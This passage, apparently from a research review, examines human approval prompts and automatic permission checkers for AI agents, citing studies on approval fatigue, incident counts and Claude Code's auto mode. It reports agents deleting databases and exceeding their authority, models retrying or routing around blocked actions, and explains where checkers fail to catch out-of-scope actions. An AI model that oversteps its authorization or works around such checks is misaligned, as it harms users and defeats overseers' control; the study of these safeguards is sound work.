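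In Anthropic's earlier autonomy study, users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving, as they gain experience, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, and it argues against rules that would require approval for every action.

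Watching an agent work is reasonable for edits that the user can reverse. But it would not have saved the PocketOS database, which an agent deleted with a single request. Users who prefer to watch still need something to hold back irreversible actions.

In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 80 of 290 users (28%) had turned off approvals, which is close to the 25% of sessions that started without checks. The similar percentages are not evidence that prompts make no difference, although one might expect a much larger share among the reports if turning off prompts were very dangerous. The reports cover 13 products and mostly an earlier period, and users may turn off prompts for different kinds of work.

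### Flagged sessions under manual and automatic checking

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions. The comparison covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ranged from a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace (0) to irreversible harm to a whole company (10), with deleting rows from a production database at 7.

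Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate in manually approved sessions at every severity level it tested.

Users or their employers chose the mode, so the comparison was not randomized. People who choose auto mode may differ in experience or work on different tasks. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow that advice put their most dangerous work in the manual group, which could make manual approval look worse even if it works well.

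The flagging alone could also create a gap. Suppose the two modes have the same number of sessions, and 24 in each do serious harm. If the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. This could happen if, for example, a blocked action makes a session more likely to be flagged. The article does not explain what triggers a flag or how many sessions of each kind Anthropic compared.

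A fairer test would assign the mode at random and grade a random sample of sessions. Until someone runs that test, the gap is weak evidence that automatic checking prevents more harm, especially since it comes from the company that sells the product. If the grading is roughly right, the 6.3% does show that serious harm can get past manual approval, but it isn't an estimate of how often that happens in ordinary sessions.

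### Why incident counts disagree

Other collections range from a few dozen to more than 1,600 incidents, largely because they count different things. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, report 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organization without an outside attacker. They work for Cyera, which sells data security. They had Claude Opus 4.7 sort 7,246 public records and then reviewed the results by hand. Deletion was the most common type of damage, with 65 cases.

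The figure of 188 is rough at best. The three main categories add up to 218, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. Their examples include robotaxis that stopped in traffic and a customer database left open to the public, neither of which resembles a language model choosing a harmful tool call. They also write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, although Railway had recovered the data a month before they published.

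Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 GitHub issues about coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed the issues to 789, and human reviewers selected the 547 from those. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations and 170 led to data loss. The reviewers rated 326 as high or critical in severity. About 3% of the issues described a safety failure, but this is not a failure rate for agents, because people open an issue when something is wrong or missing. The 547 failures also can't be added to the 290 reports, since both studies used GitHub issues about Claude Code and probably share some cases.

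*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers 487 public disclosures and separates real harm from demonstrations. Of the 202 attacks and accidents observed in practice, 179 caused real harm, compared with 5 of the 285 vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. The overall rate of harm therefore depends mainly on how many of each kind the registry includes.

Differences in where records come from can make approval look more effective than it is. Among cases in which a generative AI agent acted, Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 8% of the records for agents that needed approval and 54% of those for fully autonomous agents. However, 23 of the 25 records for agents that needed approval came from vulnerability reports or demonstrations. When they adjusted the full registry so that each group had the same mix of sources, the figures were 41% and 45%. Even the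 adjusted comparison is weak evidence of whether approval works, because only three of the 202 attacks and accidents observed in practice involved agents that needed it. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not describe how any safeguards performed.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched about 3.4 million posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 for cases of AI systems acting covertly or against their users' intentions. Some of these systems deleted files, but an incident did not have to involve lasting harm. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most promising posts a score out of 9, and those with at least 5 counted. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182.

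On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the human reviewers' consensus slightly more closely than the two reviewers agreed with each other. But the evidence was mostly screenshots, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some could be fake.

The monthly count of incidents rose from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by only 70%. This suggests that more discussion doesn't fully explain the increase, but agents weren't necessarily misbehaving at a higher rate. Agent use was also growing quickly, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone, so incidents could have increased even if each session was as safe as before.

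OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the Centre's count for July at more than 300, nearly twice June's. July's count is close to the 319 for the month ending March 12, so the rise from June does not show that incidents had doubled since the spring. Eastern Eye (2026) reports a total of more than 1,600 for the year, which the Centre considers an undercount because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and posted about on X.

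A stricter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from the AI evaluator METR, contains only 44 incidents. It includes cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of the 44 involved both overreach and deception. This standard would exclude many honest mistakes, even though they can also delete a database.

### Biases in opposite directions

Zhong and colleagues found permanent loss in 40% of the cases where they knew the outcome. In Tang and colleagues' logs, only 11 of the 1,372 episodes that damaged a system (0.8%) were hard to reverse. The two studies differ in both their definitions and how their cases were selected. People rarely post about a file they restored with one command, so public reports overstate how dramatic a typical failure is.

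Session logs, by contrast, understate harm that appears late. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a case in which Claude Code set up a business-grade database on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, at $375 a month, for a small set of development data. The developer found out six months later from a bill of about $2,400, for a setup that should have cost about $30. A log of the original session could have looked like a success. A preview showing the monthly price might have helped, but a cancel window of a day or two would not have.

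Leaks are especially easy to miss. In 8% of cases, the affected user never noticed. These cases typically involved secrets sent out silently, and they became public only because security researchers reported them. Public reports and usage records therefore probably both undercount leaks. The small share of leaks among known incidents is a poor reason to let agents send data out unchecked, because restoring a backup cannot undo a leak.

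## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

Incident reports and usage logs rarely show what a person saw before approving a harmful action, or how many such actions people refused. In an experiment, researchers decide which actions are dangerous and count how many each reviewer stops, which directly estimates the catch rate (q in the cost rule). Published estimates range from about 5% to 76%, so the conditions of each test matter as much as the number.

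### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

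Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the checker stopped alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but 5% of those it missed, so they did little to make up for its weaknesses.

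Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline suggests approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. People who click through prompts quickly may also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Unless Anthropic randomized when the dangerous command appeared, some of the decline could reflect which testers got that far.

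The comparison with the checker has a larger gap because Anthropic gives no false-block rate for either side in this experiment. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The swapped command presumably had little to do with the tester's task, which would make it easier to catch for a checker that compares each action with the user's request. Anthropic, which sells the product, does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

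These objections affect the checker's 89% figure more than the testers' 13.6%. Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behavior, but noted that the checker still missed 11% of the commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suspects that many users click by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for that, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. The experiment is more informative because it counted how often people refused commands they should have refused.

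Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan arrives before the work starts, covers many steps and describes them in ordinary language. The high rejection rate shows that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but it isn't evidence that they would notice a dangerous step, because a developer can reject a plan simply to get a different design. Even after a user approves a plan, the agent may run commands that depart from it.

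Developers' own accounts point to a similar split between reviewing work and reviewing actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of secrets, without close review. The share was 67% among the others, and chance could easily explain the difference.

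Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to production settings without reading them.

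Reviewers of agents' code become more lenient over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests, which are code changes submitted for approval before they join a project. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments per review on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell between January and June 2025, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

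Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better than justified trust, because trusting reviewers would approve more but inspect as closely as before. This inference is shaky because better code also needs fewer comments, and all the main agents received updates during the period. Without a measure of how many defects got through, the data can't show whether reviewers grew tired or learned that the agent is usually right.

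### What the prompt shows

A reviewer can also fail because the approval prompt leaves out information the reviewer needs. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation command but lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Reading the command closely would not reveal what the script does.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much people's decisions improve when they have better information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each person decided on 12 requests from an agent, six harmless and six that broke the user's restrictions, for 960 decisions in total.

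The simplest interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Another added the exact details of the tool call. The full log also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The last interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the pending action. It showed a quotation of the user's restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a short statement of the combined consequence above the buttons. In the invoice example, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with no indication of whether this broke the rules.

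| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision | Comprehension questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, and the further gain from arranging them is uncertain. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the ledger, a difference of ten. Each person made six of these decisions, so two people who approved everything would account for 12 approvals. After allowing for differences between people and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval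 from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore have helped a great deal or not at all.

The summary also did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where it should have been most useful. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either interface. A short statement may leave out too much of a long chain. The statements in the experiment were always correct, but in actual use they would come from the monitor, which failed to flag 13 of 120 violations in a separate test. A reviewer who relies on the summary could miss those as well.

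Both of the fuller interfaces took at least twice as long as the conventional prompt and led people to refuse more harmless requests. These drawbacks are minor when half the requests are dangerous. But if only one in 1,000 were dangerous and people behaved as they did in the study, the ledger would add about 15 hours of reviewing and 190 refusals of harmless requests, compared with the conventional prompt, for each additional dangerous request it stopped. People who rarely see dangerous requests would probably refuse less often, but they might also miss more of the dangerous ones. The ledger therefore makes sense for a few high-stakes actions rather than for every tool call.

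More information can also overwhelm a reviewer. Three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed errors when they had to read long records of an agent's steps. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which summarizes the studies.

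### Why the catch rates differ

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% even with the conventional prompt. The most likely reason is that the volunteers saw unsafe requests more often. On average, half the requests they saw were unsafe, so they would soon have learned to look for them. The testers saw only one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts, and had learned from every earlier prompt that approval was safe. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare.

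The two groups also had different jobs. The volunteers only had to approve or deny requests, while the testers had programming work to finish, and each prompt delayed them. In this respect, the testers were more like ordinary users, who usually open a coding agent to get work done.

Neither group had anything of its own to lose. A developer who could lose the only copy of a database may read more carefully than a paid tester in a disposable environment, and knows which database matters. The 13.6% could therefore be an underestimate for important work. Jer Crane's customers and Jason Lemkin's records were real, but no prompt appeared in either case, so the case reports can't settle how much ownership helps.

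The experiments also differed in their participants and in the kinds of action they showed, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Anthropic's experiment is the closer match for reviewing an agent that makes occasional mistakes during ordinary work, while Hossain and colleagues' is closer for a reviewer who sees only requests that a filter has already marked as suspicious.

### Attention as a limited budget

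If habituation is the problem, asking less often should help. Turan treats a reviewer's attention as a budget that each prompt draws on. In the simulation described earlier, each review beyond the reviewer's capacity lowers the catch rate for all later reviews by two percentage points. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review. If ten more dangerous actions are due before the rate reaches its minimum, an extra review at that point reduces the expected number of those caught by 0.2, so it is worthwhile only if the action being reviewed has more than a 40% chance of being dangerous.

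Anthropic's figures suggest that Turan's assumed curve overestimates how many dangerous actions reviewers catch. Even the exhausted reviewer in the simulation catches 20% of them, while Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early in their sessions. If fatigue caused the whole drop to 5%, removing it would have roughly tripled the catch rate, but people would still have approved about five of every six dangerous commands. Most of the misses need another explanation, such as low expectations of danger or hard-to-read prompts.

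Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, directly tested the effect of fewer prompts on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group decided on every action. A second group decided on only ten, including all seven that overreached, because a model had already approved eight harmless ones. The last group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

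| Who decided what to ask about | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, every action needed approval | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

Filtering by the model cut the number of prompts almost in half and raised the share that should have been refused from 39% to 70%, but the catch rate did not improve. This doesn't refute Turan's idea, since eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but it shows that people don't necessarily read a shorter list more carefully.

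The users' own rules did worst, mostly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Everything the assistant did with private data was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any legitimate actions there, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Choosing "ask" was understandable, because participants had to write the rules before knowing what the assistant would try, but it was not safe. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

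Some of these approvals may reflect tolerance rather than inattention. In the group that decided on every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't requested but many people would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. Turan found similar disagreement about shell commands and other coding actions. When a language model labeled the same 125 actions in three roles, it rated 87 safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one. The designer of a harness therefore can't assume that every user will refuse the actions the designer would refuse.

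### Watching a browser agent

Some products ask the user to watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one that studied coding sessions) tested this kind of oversight on 16 websites. Each site used one trick to manipulate visitors, such as a box that agrees to data sharing unless the visitor unchecks it. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on eight others.

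Oversight helped on the whole. People who supervised the agent avoided the trick more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (The accompanying text says that they did better in 14, which does not match the published rates.) The five tasks with the lowest rates under oversight were these:

| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
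|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful option already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems necessary | 40.0% | 25.0% |

In an earlier phase of the study, Operator ran without a supervisor and stopped to ask for confirmation in exactly these five tasks. The agent could therefore recognize when an action was sensitive, but asking a person to decide did not reliably lead to a good decision. Only about 11 people saw each version of a task, so the individual percentages are rough.

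The setup also made oversight look more effective than it would be in real use. Participants watched recordings of the agent and lost nothing by skipping one when they disagreed with it. Many stopped a task without noticing the trick, because the agent had done something else they didn't expect, such as not scrolling through the terms. The study counts this as avoidance, but someone who needed the purchase would have to continue.

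Supervising the agent narrowed what participants looked at. Several ignored everything on the page except the product the agent had picked. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons. Participants paid more attention to explicit prompts, such as those before an order, and nearly always examined them. Tang and colleagues do not report how many errors participants caught as a result.

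In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed its tests and sometimes passed them despite a defect. Participants readily found the defect when the tests failed, but often missed it and remained confident when the tests passed.

Most irreversible mistakes give no sign that anything is wrong. A payment to the wrong person, for example, goes through as smoothly as one to the right person. A preview can provide that sign, as it probably would have in William Baude's case.

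### Whether approval is mostly ritual

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies build agents makes human oversight ineffective. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about the current situation, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency that calls for a person. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing an agent wears away the skills that oversight requires.

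Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread through training. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work, a tired user's clicks become rewards. Models could then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval without inviting scrutiny. The risk is plausible, but they do not show that it has happened.

The experiments support Mitchell and colleagues' view of current prompts better than their explanation for it, which is that people's skills fade. Much of their evidence for fading skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a single session, so a long-term loss of skill isn't needed to explain the result. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the argument that people will adapt with experience. Yu and colleagues' reviewers did change with experience, but they approved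 more and commented less, which is reassuring only if the code had improved.

Human approval still has some value. By the cost rule, a 50-cent check that catches 13.6% of errors pays for itself if the action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong and more than about $3,700 is at stake. But approval is a poor last safeguard against deleting a company's database, and a company that relies on it alone should expect most dangerous commands to get through.

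The case for keeping people involved depends on asking them about fewer actions and telling them more about each one. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they could see the instructions and the history. Users challenge plans, and developers who read diffs say they take more care with dangerous commands. Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. No experiment has yet combined the conditions that matter most in practice: real danger that appears once in hundreds of actions, a reviewer with other work to do, and a rare prompt that states the consequence.

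Mitchell and colleagues also want to keep oversight, and several of their proposals suit staged execution. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the reviewer judges related actions at once. Someone other than the person who benefits from the result can approve it. Enforced breaks and rotation address reviewers' fatigue.

They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's requests to see whether the reviewer notices. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a one-time version of this test. Regular tests would measure each reviewer's catch rate and expose reviewers to apparently dangerous requests more often. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, planting one in every 50 would make apparently dangerous requests about 20 times as common. The harness would have to guarantee that a planted action can never run, and users might resent the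 interruptions. These studies did not test whether the practice would raise the catch rate for real errors.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action. At present, a prompt to edit a backed-up file can look the same as one to edit the only copy. These labels would have to be accurate, though, and Waghmare and Sufi's review found that labels for partly reversible actions were often wrong.

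An agent may get around even a well-judged refusal. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, after which the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Refusing a request blocks one command, but the user usually wants to prevent the result. To enforce that, the harness has to detect when the agent attempts the same deletion or upload with a different command, without relying on the reviewer to notice it again.

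## Tests of software that decides when an agent must stop or ask

People approve most dangerous commands when they review many prompts, so developers have handed part of the decision to software. They can train the agent to stop and ask before a risky step, or have an automatic checker review each action.

### Agents trained to ask

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, could order groceries, book tickets and send email. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were at least partly irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date, a wrong food order and two bulk removals of email labels.

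OpenAI then sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it, and set three levels of protection. For actions such as purchases and emails, OpenAI trained the model to prepare everything and ask for confirmation before the last step. On sensitive sites such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Operator was also supposed to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions and stock trades.

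On 607 test tasks, OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. In a separate test, it refused 94% of the tasks it should have refused. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but this assumes that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. If users caught 45%, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with a conventional prompt, confirmations would stop about 41% of mistakes (0.92 × 0.45). If they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, confirmations would stop about 13%. The 92% figure also does not measure how often Operator asked for confirmation unnecessarily.

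OpenAI's later agents scored about the same. In OpenAI's tests, a version of Operator built on the o3 model asked in 94% of cases and before every financial transaction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives 91% overall and 100% for financial transactions, though OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate because of flaws in the test. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the three models scored 93% or 94% on general confirmations and between 98% and 100% on financial transactions. The tests may have changed, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, a model that scores 98% fails to ask before one transaction in 50. A harness that held every payment until the user approved it would not depend on the model to ask.

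OpenAI now gives its models written instructions on when to ask, called a confirmation policy, which it can update without retraining them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares results with and without this policy in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks had vague instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each had a safe way to finish. The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes.

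| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol: without / with policy | GPT-6 Astra: without / with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8 / 8.0 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 / 7.4 | 6.8 / 4.3 |
| Data leak | 14.1 / 8.8 | 4.3 / 4.5 |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9 / 8.4 | 1.7 / 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The policy more than halved the older model's overall rate, mainly by preventing unauthorized transactions. It made much less difference to Astra, which did better without the policy than Sol did with it. Astra's leaks did not decline. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so these percentages are not estimates of how often the models cause harm in ordinary use.

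Astra also powers "dots", personal agents that OpenAI launched later that month. A dot runs continuously on its own cloud computer and handles recurring work, so permission for one task may no longer apply to the next. In one test, OpenAI changed the environment partway through a task, for example by revoking a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 runs, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed.

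Dots did worse when they had to infer the limits from business records and context. In sequences of related tasks, they moderately exceeded their authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. For example, they might carry information from one task into an unrelated one, or edit a shared document. OpenAI found no severe cases, but the increase matters for an agent that may handle hundreds of tasks.

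### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

A separate checker does not rely on the agent to recognize its own mistakes. The best documented one is Claude Code's auto mode. It is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If a downloaded project's settings would turn off permission checks, Claude Code starts with manual approval instead.

Anthropic described the design in March 2026. Each tool call goes through up to three steps:

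1. Tools that only read or search run at once, as do commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these approvals, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the checker.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once. Anthropic's reason is that the user can review them through version control.
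3. Everything else goes to the checker, a second model. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The checker works in two stages. In the first, it answers only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

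The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Without the explanations, the agent can't persuade the checker that a deletion is safe. Leaving out the results keeps prompt injections in files and web pages away from the checker. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. But the checker can't always determine where a detail came from. If an agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that ID, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

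In Anthropic's other tests, adding the explanations and results made the checker worse at catching overeager actions. The checker missed the fewest when it was shown only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

When the harness blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, it stops the agent and prompts the user. If the agent follows the instruction, this partly addresses the problem of agents continuing by another route after a refusal.

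OpenAI tested how two models behave just after auto-review, a checker in Codex, has blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle came from the environment instead, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, though most of these situations had low stakes.

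### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 overeager actions from real sessions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Error | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempted leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut wrong blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also released some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. Even at this low rate, wrong blocks can outnumber correct ones. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, the checker would correctly block about eight calls in 10,000 and wrongly block about 40. That may be acceptable, because after a wrong block the agent usually makes one more attempt without interrupting the user.

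The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, and a checker tends to do better on cases it was tuned on than on new ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but interpreted the user's earlier statements or approvals too broadly. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the checker counted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the checker's instructions, but the drawbacks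 of every rewrite outweighed its benefits.

Anthropic's later experiment with human testers may have avoided this weakness, because with a planted command there is no earlier request that the checker could mistake for consent.

### An independent test with vague requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where consent is hardest to judge. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete old files or remove code branches. The user's goal is clear, but the request may leave open which items the agent may touch, how much it may affect or how much risk is acceptable. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorization.

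Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) never reached the checker because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual cleanup command was unavailable, agents often edited the file that recorded which items existed. The miss rate for these cleanup tasks was 92.9%. Version control is a reasonable safeguard for source code, but it can't protect a running service that acts on the edited file before anyone reviews the change.

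The checker also did badly on the 160 actions it examined. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized actions and 31.9% of the authorized ones, so its decisions gave almost no information about whether an action was authorized.

As Ji and colleagues point out, the two tests used very different actions, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which a person had recognized that something was wrong. In AmPermBench, the limit that the agent broke was often missing from the request. The false-block rates also differ because most ordinary calls in a coding session look harmless, whereas every authorized action in AmPermBench changes something, and many are deletions or cancellations. The 17% is therefore probably the better guide for a programmer working in a private project, while the AmPermBench figures are probably better for someone who asks an agent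 to clean up a server shared with colleagues.

A false-block rate of 31.9% would also make auto mode hard to use for such work. An agent doing only legitimate work would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 63 calls, compared with about 5,000 calls at a rate of 0.4%.

### The November 2026 retest

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. They counted only actions that reached a checker, and they used programs instead of a language model to decide which actions were authorized.

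Claude Code's checker missed 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorized ones. Codex's missed 93% and blocked 10%, and Qwen Code's missed 80% and blocked 31%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized actions.

Claude Code's 54% miss rate comes from 13 misses in 24 out-of-scope actions. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same actions again, its checker missed 10 in one test and 16 in another, so the 54% does not show that the checker had improved since April.

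The agents proposed an out-of-scope action for at most 3% of requests that named the exact target, compared with 34% to 63% of requests that gave only a range of ticket numbers. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) also found that agents built on various models overstepped when instructions were incomplete. Clear requests therefore leave fewer bad actions for a checker to catch.

Stronger checker models did not solve the problem. For Codex, the stronger model missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, while the standard one missed 77. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which the program treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

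More information about the targets didn't reduce misses either. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions using the same procedure. On average, the models missed 58% with the standard information, 62% when they also saw tool results, and 59% when they saw each item's current owner and status as well.

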